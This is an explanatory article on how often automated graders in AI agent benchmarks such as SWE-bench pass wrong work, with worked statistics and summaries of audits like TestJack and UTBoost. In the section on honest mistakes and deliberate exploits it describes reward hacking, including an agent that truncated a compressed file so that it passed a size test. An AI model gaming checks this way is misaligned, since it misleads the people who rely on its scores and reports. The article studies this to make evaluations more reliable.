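# False-positive rates of automated graders in agent benchmarks and training environments

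## What automated graders check, and what counts as a false positive

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and train them on similar collections. People can rarely check every attempt by hand, so an automated grader decides whether the agent did what the task required. A false positive is a failed attempt that the grader passes.

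A task is an instruction together with a grader. The environment is what the agent acts on, such as a folder of source code, a database or a simulated shop. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, give the example of a cloned Airbnb site. The agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer. A run is one complete attempt at a task. Models behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators often give an agent the same task several times. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) uses the word "outcome" for what an agent has actually brought about by the end of a run, which can differ from what it writes. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

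In a benchmark, the share of runs that pass becomes the agent's score. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, each verdict becomes a reward, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. The two uses are closely related. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, calls the verdict on each run a "reward" and reports the average reward as its main score. Labs also collect successful runs as examples for a model to imitate, as Barber and Denain describe. A grader's mistakes affect all of these uses. According to *ARE* (2025), a paper on a platform for agent environments, passing a failed run or failing a successful one can lead to flawed evaluations or collapsed training. People who work on training often say "verifier" where people who work on benchmarks say "grader",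 and NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Gym training software uses the two words as synonyms.

### The main kinds of grader

The usual grader for programming tasks is a set of unit tests, short programs that call the agent's code and compare the result with an expected one. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 reported issues from open-source Python projects. A patch (a change to the code) passes if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others. A variant called fuzz testing runs the agent's code and a trusted implementation on the same automatically generated inputs and compares the outputs. Tests of either kind cover only some of the situations the code will face. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers in that field therefore call a patch "plausible" if it passes its tests, and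 "correct" only if it meets the requirement wherever it applies.

A state check compares the final state of a database, file system or website with an expected state. In τ-bench, the shop's database at the end of the conversation must be identical to the one that the annotated correct actions produce. Only changes to the database count, so the agent may talk to the customer however it likes and look up anything.

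Text matching checks whether the agent's reply matches a stored answer in full or contains it as a substring. τ-bench uses substring search alongside its state check. In one task, a customer asks how much money each of two options would save, and the agent's replies must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The benchmark scores the state check and the text match as 0 or 1 and multiplies the two scores, so a run must satisfy both checks to pass.

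A language-model judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an output or a run succeeded, often using a list of criteria. Judges suit open-ended work such as research reports, where success can't be defined as matching a stored string or database state. Anthropic warns that judges' verdicts vary from one call to the next and that developers need to calibrate them against human graders.

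### When a pass is wrong

A false negative is the opposite mistake, in which the grader rejects a correct output. Anthropic gives an example in which an agent is asked to write a script but isn't told where to save it, and the tests check only one location. An agent that saves a working script elsewhere fails.

Both definitions depend on what the task's designer counts as correct. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in graders used for training, Gupta and Joshi (2026) define errors relative to the reward the designer intends. If the grader reads only the final answer, a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive when the designer wants sound reasoning, but not when the designer wants only the answer. Similarly, in τ-bench, an agent that returns an item without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the shop's rules but can still leave the database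 exactly as the grader expects. Yao, Shinn and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. Anthropic reports a case that is harder to classify. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. Whether the grader was wrong depends on whose interests the task was meant to serve.

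Auditors who look for false positives often compare an output with the reference solution, the known correct answer supplied with the task. A difference between the two is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove the output is wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that two patches may return different but equally permissible results, or differ only on inputs the task doesn't cover. Someone still has to decide from the stated requirement whether the difference is a fault, and sometimes the requirement is too vague to decide it.

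*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when the grader's verdict correctly indicates whether the agent solved the task. A test suite that passes a faulty patch breaks outcome validity. An answer key left in the environment breaks task validity, because an agent can then succeed without the ability being measured.

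### Four quantities with similar names

Audits of graders report four different numbers, and readers easily take one for another.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Wrong outputs that pass, divided by all wrong outputs | If a run has failed, how likely is the grader to pass it? |
| Wrong share of passes | Wrong outputs that pass, divided by all passes | If a run has passed, how likely is it to be wrong? |
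| Share of exposed tasks | Tasks whose grader accepts at least one known wrong output, divided by all tasks | How many tasks can a wrong output pass? |
| Score inflation | Reported success rate minus true success rate, in percentage points | How far is the published score from the truth? |

The false-negative rate mirrors the false-positive rate: it is the share of correct outputs that the grader rejects.

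An invented example shows how a grader's false-positive rate can differ from the share of its passes that are wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 400 really succeed, and the grader has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 5%. It passes 380 of the 400 correct runs and 60 of the 600 wrong ones. The agent's score is therefore 44%, only 4 percentage points above the true 40%, but 13.6% of the passes are wrong (60 of 440). If the same agent gets harder tasks and only 100 of its 1,000 runs really succeed, a grader with the same error rates passes 95 correct runs and 90 wrong ones, so 48.6% of the 185 passes are wrong. The table adds an easy set of tasks on which 800 runs succeed.

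| Runs that really succeed, of 1,000 | 800 | 400 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs passed | 760 | 380 | 95 |
| Wrong runs passed | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Reported score | 78% | 44% | 18.5% |
| Score inflation, in points | −2 | +4 | +8.5 |
| Wrong share of passes | 2.6% | 13.6% | 48.6% |

When the same grader is used on harder tasks, a larger share of its passes are wrong, because there are more failures to pass by mistake and fewer successes. The same thing happens in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results from a fairly accurate test are false. So a higher share of wrong passes on a difficult benchmark than on an easy one does not by itself prove that the difficult benchmark's grader is worse.

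The arithmetic fits in one line. If *s* is the true success rate, *a* the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate, then

reported score = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for language-model judges, which also applies to other graders. The two kinds of error cancel when *s* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is two thirds in the example. The grader overstates success when *s* is lower than this and understates it when *s* is higher, as in the column for 800. The errors also shrink the differences between agents' scores. If the 400 and the 100 successes belonged to two agents on the same tasks, the better agent would succeed four times as often, but its reported score of 44% would be less than two and a half times the other's 18.5%.

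If both error rates are known, the true success rate is the reported score minus *a*, divided by 1 − *a* − *b*. For the reported 44%, this gives 34/85, or 40%. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates from a sample that humans have also labelled. The sample has to include outputs that the grader rejected, because the false-positive rate is a fraction of all wrong outputs, including those the grader caught. Auditing only the passes takes less work, but it measures the share of passes that are wrong rather than the false-positive rate.

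The choice of measure can change the result substantially. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to write new tests for 4,487 passing runs on five programming benchmarks, and found that 1,545 of those runs violated a task requirement. The wrong share of passes is therefore 34.4%. Removing those passes lowers the overall score from 50.6% to 33.2%, so the score inflation is 17.4 points. The audit did not examine the 4,375 rejected runs. If all of them were wrong and the new tests caught every wrong pass, the false-positive rate would be about 26%. An audit that checks only passing runs can lower a score but not raise it, because any correct runs that were rejected stay rejected.

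Papers use the term "false positive" differently, so the name of a rate doesn't reliably indicate its denominator. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), on graders used in training, divides accepted wrong outputs by all wrong outputs, which is the usual statistical definition of a false-positive rate. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses "FPR" for the share of passes that are wrong, with thirty runs already labelled successful as the denominator. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) uses "false positive" for a patch that the audit had flagged as a wrong pass but that turned out to match the reference solution, so the error was in the audit and not the grader.

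The share of exposed tasks differs most from the other measures because it counts tasks, regardless of how often wrong passes occur. Suppose the first 1,000 runs in the example were ten runs on each of 100 tasks. The 60 wrong passes could all fall on six tasks or be spread over sixty, so the runs alone could show that anywhere from 6% to 60% of tasks are exposed, with the same score and false-positive rate. Auditors usually search for exposed tasks by having a language model try to write outputs that pass without solving the task, then counting the tasks on which it succeeds. A more capable or persistent model will find more of them, so Rajan treats the result as a description of both the tests and the attacking model, to be reported with the model's name.

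### Honest mistakes and deliberate exploits

None of these counts depends on why an output was wrong. Yao, Wang and colleagues compare two passing runs from one programming benchmark. In the first, the agent had to let users of a small programming language assign new values to selected elements of a list. Its code copied the values one at a time. This works unless a program assigns a list to itself in reverse order. The code then overwrites elements it still has to read, so 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 1. The tests used only separate lists, so they did not catch the fault. In the second run, a test checked that a compressed snapshot was shorter than a baseline. The agent's code cut bytes off the end of a valid compressed file until it was short enough, which left a file that no program could decompress. A comment in the code read "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible".

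The first agent overlooked a case, while the second shaped its output to fit the check, which researchers call reward hacking. Some definitions of a false positive cover only reward hacking. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), for example, describes "false-positive rewards" as ones that an agent obtains by exploiting leaked answers, defective reference solutions or missing checks. The distinction doesn't affect the score, since both runs are wrong and both count as successes. It is also often hard to make from the output alone, because few agents leave a comment as plain as the second agent's.

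How far a measured false-positive rate can be trusted depends partly on whether the agent is trying to exploit the grader. The rate describes the grader's behaviour on a particular collection of wrong outputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* notes that its best result, a rate of zero, holds for the cases generated for the study and not for every possible output. If the collection consists of honest failures, the rate reflects how often ordinary mistakes happen to fall into gaps in the tests. An agent that looks for those gaps will find them more often. Suppose that the agent begins to exploit the grader on the harder tasks of the invented example, and the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 30%. The grader then passes 270 of the 900 wrong runs and 95 of the 100 correct ones. The score rises to 36.5%, although the agent still succeeds in only 10% of runs.

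## Test suites that accept wrong software patches

Several groups have audited the unit tests of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 projects. Developers often report scores on a subset, either the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified or the 300 of SWE-bench Lite. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen tasks for Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists three problems with the original benchmark: tests that reject correct solutions, vague descriptions of the issue, and set-ups in which tests fail regardless of the solution. The name "Verified" can mislead because the list doesn't include tests that accept wrong solutions.

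### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Every task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have already resolved with a pull request. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other developers review before adding it to the project. Each task's pull request contains a change to the program, which serves as the reference solution, and changes to one or more test files, which are used for grading.

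1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It does not see the new tests.
2. The agent edits the code, and its edits form the patch.
3. The grader applies the patch to the old code and adds the pull request's changes to the test files.
4. It runs the test files that the pull request changed.
5. A parser, a small program that searches the test log for fixed text patterns, extracts the name and result of each test.
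6. The grader compares these results with two lists. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and succeeded after the developer's fix, so they show whether the issue is gone. Pass-to-pass tests succeeded both before and after the fix, so they show whether the patch has broken something. The patch passes if every test on both lists succeeds.

The grader runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so it can accept a patch that breaks a part of the program tested in other files. Developers write the tests in the changed files to check one particular fix, and have little reason to test for mistakes that fix doesn't make. The grader can also parse the test log incorrectly, so that a failed test doesn't count.

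*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's Point2D type, which represents points in the plane, does not allow imaginary coordinates. SymPy normally evaluates expressions as it builds them, but users can switch this off. In issue sympy-22714, creating the point (1, 2) with evaluation off failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted".

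The bug was in how SymPy checked for imaginary coordinates. It called `im`, a function that returns the imaginary part of a number, and treated any nonzero result as imaginary. With evaluation off, `im` returns something that Python counts as true whatever the number is, so SymPy rejected every coordinate. The reference solution explicitly checks whether the imaginary part is known to differ from zero. The patch from an agent called CodeStory instead skips the check when evaluation is off. The point (1, 2) then works, and the patch passes. But with evaluation off, SymPy now also creates points with imaginary coordinates, which it used to reject. Wang and colleagues' new test tries to create such a point, which raises the error with the reference solution but not with CodeStory's patch.

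The developer who fixed the bug had kept the check, so testing that it still worked may have seemed unnecessary. Researchers in automated program repair saw patches like CodeStory's before language models could write them. According to Wang and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found in 2015 that most of the passing patches they examined amounted to deleting the faulty functionality. In another 2015 study, people who read 84 passing patches judged only 11 correct.

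### Reading passing patches by hand

The direct way to find wrong passes is to read the patches. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) did this in *SWE-Bench+* for SWE-agent, an open-source agent running on GPT-4 that then led the SWE-bench leaderboard. Its published results counted 286 of the 2,294 tasks as solved, a score of 12.47%. The team kept the 251 patches whose logs confirmed that all tests had passed. Three researchers independently compared each patch with the reference solution, and the whole team discussed disagreements. They judged 91 patches correct, which would lower the score to 3.97%.

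Only part of that fall comes from weak tests, as the counts show.

| Group of patches | Patches | Points of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Log does not confirm that all tests succeeded | 35 | 1.5 |
| Issue or its comments contain the solution | 82 | 3.6 |
| Weak tests accepted a faulty patch | 78 | 3.4 |
| Correct | 91 | 4.0 |

Leaked solutions are a problem of task validity, since a patch copied from the issue may well be correct. The figure that bears on false positives is the 78 patches, or 31% of the confirmed passes. (The paper also gives a corrected score of 5.49% in one place. That is the result of removing the leaked and faulty patches but keeping the 35 unconfirmed ones.)

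Of the 78 patches, Aleithan and colleagues classed 32 as incorrect and 37 as incomplete. In one incomplete patch, an agent copied part of a Django developer's fix but left out the code that checks whether an event loop is running. The researchers included the other 9 patches because the agent changed a different file or function from the developer, which is a reason for suspicion but weak proof that a patch is wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' own, some by changing other places in the code.

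One of the published examples of an incorrect fix may well be correct. Django's developers wanted a way to go through an ordered set backwards. The reference solution reverses the dictionary that stores the set's members, while the agent's patch reverses the dictionary's keys. Aleithan and colleagues write that the outputs are entirely different, but reversing a dictionary in Python means going through its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as they describe them, should do the same thing. The 31% is probably somewhat too high for this agent.

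The same researchers found that 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches on Verified (22%) were incorrect or incomplete, as were 8 of 54 on Lite (15%). The screening for Verified evidently left in many weak tests.

They also collected 548 newer tasks without leaked solutions and ran four agents on them. On average, they judged about two thirds of the passing patches to be wrong. This figure deserves less weight than the others. Of the 78 patches they judged wrong, 48 were faulted for changing a different place in the code, and for two of the agents the counts by category do not add up to the stated totals. Each agent also passed at most 42 of the 548 tasks, and a low success rate by itself raises the share of passes that are wrong.

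### Running more tests on the same patches

Wang and colleagues studied 877 passing patches that three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) had produced for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all the test files in each project on the patches, including those that SWE-bench ignores, and counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference solution passed. To rule out tests that fail at random, they ran those tests 20 more times on the reference solution. They also excluded tests of coding conventions such as trailing spaces.

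This showed that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) were wrong. The three agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One of CodeStory's patches was supposed to make Django encode session data in an older format under a certain setting. It passed the tests in the pull request's files but failed an existing test of the matching decoder, in a file the pull request had not changed. The project's developers had already written these tests, so using them takes only computing time and the work of sorting out the ones that check style.

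Wang and colleagues built a program called PatchDiff to look for faults that no existing test covers. It uses differential testing, which means searching for behaviour that differs between an agent's patch and the reference solution. PatchDiff finds the functions that either patch changed, records how the project's own tests reach them, and selects up to ten functions that these tests call directly. For each one, it gives a language model, GPT-4o-mini, both patches and the relevant code, and prompts it for tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. It runs each new test 20 times under each patch and counts the test only if it passes every time under one and fails at least once under the other.

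PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Of these, 215 had passed all the developers' tests. Discarding every patch that differed would have cut Learn-by-interact's lead over OpenHands from 7.2 points to 2.2. To find out which differences were real faults, Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

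Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did. Six resolved it for only some of the inputs the issue covers. Three contained an unrelated change that caused a fault, and two contained plain errors, such as a reference to an undefined exception type.

The undecided cases mostly come from issues with too little detail. In one, the Python plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file because part of the figure, the canvas, could not be stored. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas when saving, so the reloaded figure lacks it. The reference solution keeps it available. The only request in the issue is to fix the error, so it is unclear whether a figure without its canvas is acceptable.

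### From the sample to a rate

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches are wrong. If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 differing patches are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests even though PatchDiff found no difference, bringing the total to about 97 of 877. Wang and colleagues report the resulting score inflation as 6.2 percentage points in the abstract but 6.4 in the introduction and results section. The higher figure fits the counts better, since 97 patches are 6.5% of the 1,500 attempts (three agents on 500 tasks each).

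The 11% is a cautious estimate because it counts all the undecided patches as correct. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. The estimate also assumes that a patch is correct if neither the developers' tests nor PatchDiff found a problem, although PatchDiff relied on a small model and tried a limited number of functions. But sampling error could have made the estimate too high. Wang and colleagues give a margin of 9.4 points for their sample, which translates into a range of roughly 8% to 14% for the estimate. Wu and colleagues report only the raw counts, because extrapolating from them depends on the sample being typical.

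More reviewers might not settle the undecided cases. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five independent opinions on each. All five agreed on only 118 patches. New tests can expose errors in human judgements, but they also produce false alarms. In a different set of 257 patches that people had labelled correct, generated tests flagged 16 as faulty. Closer inspection showed that ten of those labels were wrong and the other six flags were false alarms.

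### Correcting the leaderboard

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied how much weak tests affect agent rankings. They used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench Lite and Verified, then ran them on the agent patches submitted to the public leaderboards. When a patch and the reference solution gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case to decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

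For example, an issue in Seaborn, a statistical graphics library, asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in either of its two inputs, x and y. The original test only had values missing from both. One agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists differed in length. The function therefore still failed when a value was missing from x alone.

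Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, 23 in Lite and 26 in Verified (some tasks belong to both). The additional tests rejected 170 of the 599 passing patches on the 23 Lite tasks (28.4%) and 92 of the 584 on the 26 Verified tasks (15.7%). These percentages cover only tasks already known to have inadequate tests, so they are not estimates for all passing patches.

The parser alone caused many wrong passes. Some test logs split an entry over two lines, and the parser then mistook a line of description, such as "Regression for #9362", for the test's name. The test lists for more than half of the tasks contained the same kind of error. With a better parser and corrected lists, 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified changed from passes to failures. On Verified, that is almost as many as the additional tests caught.

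Together, the two corrections removed 176 passes on Lite and 169 on Verified. This changed the rank of 18 of 44 agents on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. Amazon's agent had led the Verified leaderboard with 55.0%, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%.

A few wrong passes were enough to change ranks because the agents' scores were so close. On average, an agent on Verified lost fewer than four passes, or about three quarters of a percentage point. This is much less than the inflation that Wang and colleagues estimate. UTBoost lowered OpenHands's score from 53.0% to 51.8%, a difference of six patches, but Wang and colleagues found 19 wrong patches from the same agent just by running the developers' existing tests. UTBoost's counts are therefore best read as a minimum.

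### Why the estimates for Verified differ

Later audits of Verified used newer models to write the tests, and their results differ widely. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that adds tests for code the original tests don't reach, then generates faulty solutions that still pass and adds tests that reject those too. Wu and colleagues report that the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.8%. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote tests to distinguish passing patches from the reference solution and overturned 26.8% of the passes. Using TestJack, Yao and colleagues refuted only 7.6% of the passes they checked on Verified.

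The rates differ partly because the patches came from different agents and partly because the audits accept different proof of a fault. SWE-Proof's figure is close to the 29.6% that PatchDiff found, and both count any difference from the reference solution that a test can reveal. TestJack counts a fault only if the task's text calls for the behaviour under test. SWE-ABS falls in between. Its tests draw on the reference solution, but before the main evaluation its developers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests demanded details peculiar to that solution. Audits that judge patches against the issue are the better guide to how often a pass is wrong, though they will miss faults that can't be proved from the issue.

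A stricter standard is whether a project would accept the patch. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of projects in Verified to review patches from five models without knowing who had written them. They would have turned down roughly half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of the developers' original fixes. They turned down some patches because they did not resolve the issue or broke other code, and others because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A badly written patch that does what the issue asks is a correct pass by SWE-bench's standard, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passes are false positives.

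### Reviews that start from failures

OpenAI has reviewed both SWE-bench Verified and its successor, and the results are easily misread as evidence about wrong passes. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that OpenAI would stop reporting scores on the benchmark because models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory and because of problems with the tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

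Nearly all of these faults cause the grader to reject correct work. In 49 tasks, the tests require a specific implementation detail. In one of these, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a solution that uses another name fails. In 26 tasks, the tests check for behavior that the issue doesn't describe. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the agent gets the description of only one. The other 7 tasks have miscellaneous faults.

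*OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, on the website Clauday, nevertheless says the 59.4% figure means that tests both reject correct fixes and pass wrong ones. Another site, Theory Delta, reports it as a share of all the problems in the benchmark, without mentioning that OpenAI had picked out the hard ones. Rajan, who deliberately searched for wrong patches that pass, correctly describes OpenAI's finding as the opposite error, in which tests reject correct patches.

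Strict tests can also make a model look better than it is. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's later release notes. The patch was correct and the tests were right to accept it, but the pass partly measured memory.

OpenAI could not have learned how common wrong passes are from the tasks it reviewed, because it chose only tasks that a model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks with tests so lax that almost any attempt passes, and another 50 with tests so strict that almost none does. A capable model will pass the lax tasks in nearly all of its runs and the strict ones in very few. Reviewers will therefore see nearly all the strict tests and hardly any of the lax ones, and will conclude that the benchmark's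 tests are too strict. They may still find some lax tests, since a model can pass a task in some runs and fail it in others, but they can't use this sample to estimate how many the whole benchmark contains.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified as having tests that require more than the issue states. Among tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, the 30 best submissions solved the flagged ones 41% of the time and the others 93%. These figures suggest that picking tasks that models fail brings in a disproportionate number with strict tests.

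In February OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks, which involve longer changes and several programming languages. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks that might be faulty. Language-model agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%.

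This time lax tests had their own category, "low-coverage tests", which check so little of the requested feature that incomplete work can pass. They were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Most of the broken tasks therefore had other faults, chiefly tests that are too strict and instructions that leave out or misstate what the tests require. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, likewise lists insufficient tests as the main defect in only 34 of the 731 tasks.

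The shares of 4.1% and 9.4% are probably too low. Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which tasks with lax tests seldom produce. When Yao and colleagues checked passing runs on SWE-bench Pro, they refuted 29.2% of them. This is a share of passes rather than tasks, but that difference is unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI puts the best models' pass rate on the benchmark at 80.3%. At that rate, 9.4% of the tasks would account for only about 12% of the passes even if models always passed them. So either many more tasks have lax tests than OpenAI's reviewers found, or Yao and colleagues count as violations some faults that the engineers would have accepted.

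## Checking each passing run with newly written tests

UTBoost and SWE-ABS add tests to a task once and then run them on every patch. TestJack, the method behind the 29.2% figure for SWE-bench Pro, writes new tests for each passing run. This takes far more work, but it can catch mistakes that nobody would guess from reading the task.

### Tests written before anyone sees a run

*SWE-ABS* creates its tests without looking at what agents submit. GPT-5 first writes tests from the issue, the reference solution and the developers' own tests. It then adds tests for unexecuted lines that affect the changed lines or depend on them. Finally, it adds tests that reject mutants, which are deliberately faulty versions of the reference solution.

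The first batch of tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Tests covering the unexecuted lines raised this only to 198, while tests based on the mutants raised it to 251. One Django task involves passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The reference solution converts the password to a string. Twenty-five of the agents' patches don't, and they passed because the original test used only the password "secret", which is already a string.

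An auditor can foresee this fault because the reference solution contains the step that the patches lack. But relying on the reference solution also made the tests for 53 tasks too strict. Even after the developers' corrections, those tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejected patches.

A mistake that comes from an agent's own design may have no counterpart in the reference solution. Yao and colleagues give an example from DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark by the company Datacurve. The task is to add a new kind of cookie store to HTTPX, a Python library for web requests, and 42 runs passed. A language model that had seen none of the runs wrote nine new tests, two of which rejected 11 runs between them. One of these tests gave the store to a single request. The instructions require this to work, but the benchmark's own tests only gave the store to a whole client.

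An agent then audited three of the remaining 31 runs and found a different fault in each:

- The first run's code removed dots from both ends of a cookie's domain name, although only leading dots should go. It therefore accepted cookies that it should have rejected.
- The second lost the "Secure" mark when it imported cookies from another store, so cookies meant for encrypted connections could go out over unencrypted ones. The benchmark tested importing and tested the Secure mark, but never the two together.
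- The third sent secure cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections as well as HTTPS, although the instructions allow only HTTPS.

Tests for these three faults rejected 13 of the 31 runs. The instructions don't mention trailing dots, so a test writer would have had little reason to try them before seeing the first run's code.

### How TestJack audits a run

TestJack consists of two agents, both running on GPT-5.5. The first searches for faults in four steps.

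1. It sets up three copies of the project, one with the audited patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither. If a benchmark test already succeeds on the unpatched copy, its success is no evidence that the patch works.
2. It breaks the instructions into separate requirements. For each one, it notes whether the benchmark tests it and whether the patch implements it.
3. It searches for behaviour that the tests leave unchecked. It records which branches of the new code never run during testing, and makes small deliberate changes to the code to see whether any test fails. It also checks for signs of reward hacking, such as stored answers or code that detects when a test is running.
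4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test of the behaviour that the instructions call for, then runs the test on the patch and on the reference solution. It gets up to three attempts per run.

The second agent reviews the new tests. It takes requirements only from the instructions and ignores the reference solution, so it doesn't mistake one developer's choices for part of the task. It labels each test valid, questionable or invalid. TestJack refutes a run if the run fails at least one valid test.

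Yao and colleagues call such a test a witness test. It must check something the task requires, the reference solution must pass it, and the audited patch must fail it. Running the test on the reference solution guards against a model that misreads the instructions and expects the wrong result, since the reference solution will usually fail a test like that. Requiring the test to check something the task requires guards against differences that don't matter, such as the wording of an error message. PatchDiff didn't have this requirement, so people had to sort its findings by hand.

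The reasoning behind the conditions assumes that three sets of behaviour are nested:

checked by the benchmark's tests ⊆ required by the task ⊆ shown by the reference solution.

Wrong passes occur when a run lacks behaviour that the task requires but the benchmark's tests don't check. If the reference solution also lacks something the task requires, a legitimate test of that requirement fails on the reference solution, so TestJack discards the test and a wrong pass can go undetected. If the benchmark's tests check for more than the task requires, the benchmark rejects correct runs, which TestJack never examines because it checks only passing runs.

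### A refuted run

One of the refuted runs comes from SWE-bench Pro. The task was to make Navidrome, a music server, track the image files available for each album. The instructions explicitly require a new database column for the image paths and a full rescan of the music collection once the column exists.

The agent, running on GPT-5.6, changed the scanner to collect image filenames and added a field for them to the program's description of an album. It didn't write the migration, the code that changes the database, so the program refers to a column that doesn't exist.

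The benchmark grades this task with a single scanner test. The test's one changed assertion checks that scanning a folder finds the file `cover.jpg`, and this check doesn't need a database. Grading executed only 6.7% of the lines the patch added.

TestJack's witness test creates a temporary database with Navidrome's migrations and checks for the column. The instructions call for the column, the reference solution creates it, and the agent's patch does not, so the test meets all three conditions. Tests that Navidrome's developers had already written also fail on the patch with the error "no such column: image_files", but the benchmark doesn't run them.

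A second case, from the Open Library website's code, is less clear-cut. Users' notes on books can conflict when the site merges two records, and the task was to keep the conflicting notes and report the number of conflicts. The agent's code undoes the whole operation at the first conflict and always reports one. The benchmark's only example has one conflict, so reporting one is correct in that case. Yao and colleagues concede that the instructions include the phrase "one failure" and could be read as permitting the code to undo everything. They base the refutation on other tests, including one in which a note without a conflict should have moved but didn't. They make no claim about whether the agent intended to exploit the grader.

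### The share of wrong passes on five benchmarks

Yao and colleagues audited every passing run in a collection of 8,862 runs. For the two SWE-bench benchmarks, they ran GPT-5.6 twice on each task. For the other three, they used runs of several versions of Claude Opus and GPT, and of Gemini 3.1 Pro, that the benchmarks' developers had published. They covered all 113 tasks in DeepSWE, but only 13 of the 87 in SkillsBench and 2 of the 20 in SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming projects.

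| Benchmark | Runs | Passes | Refuted passes | Wrong share of passes | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 23.8% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 23.5% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 26.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| All | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 26.1% |

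The last column is not in the paper but is calculated from its counts, by dividing the refuted passes by the refuted passes plus the failed runs. On Verified, for example, 195 runs failed and TestJack refuted 61 passes, so the grader passed 61 of 256 wrong runs.

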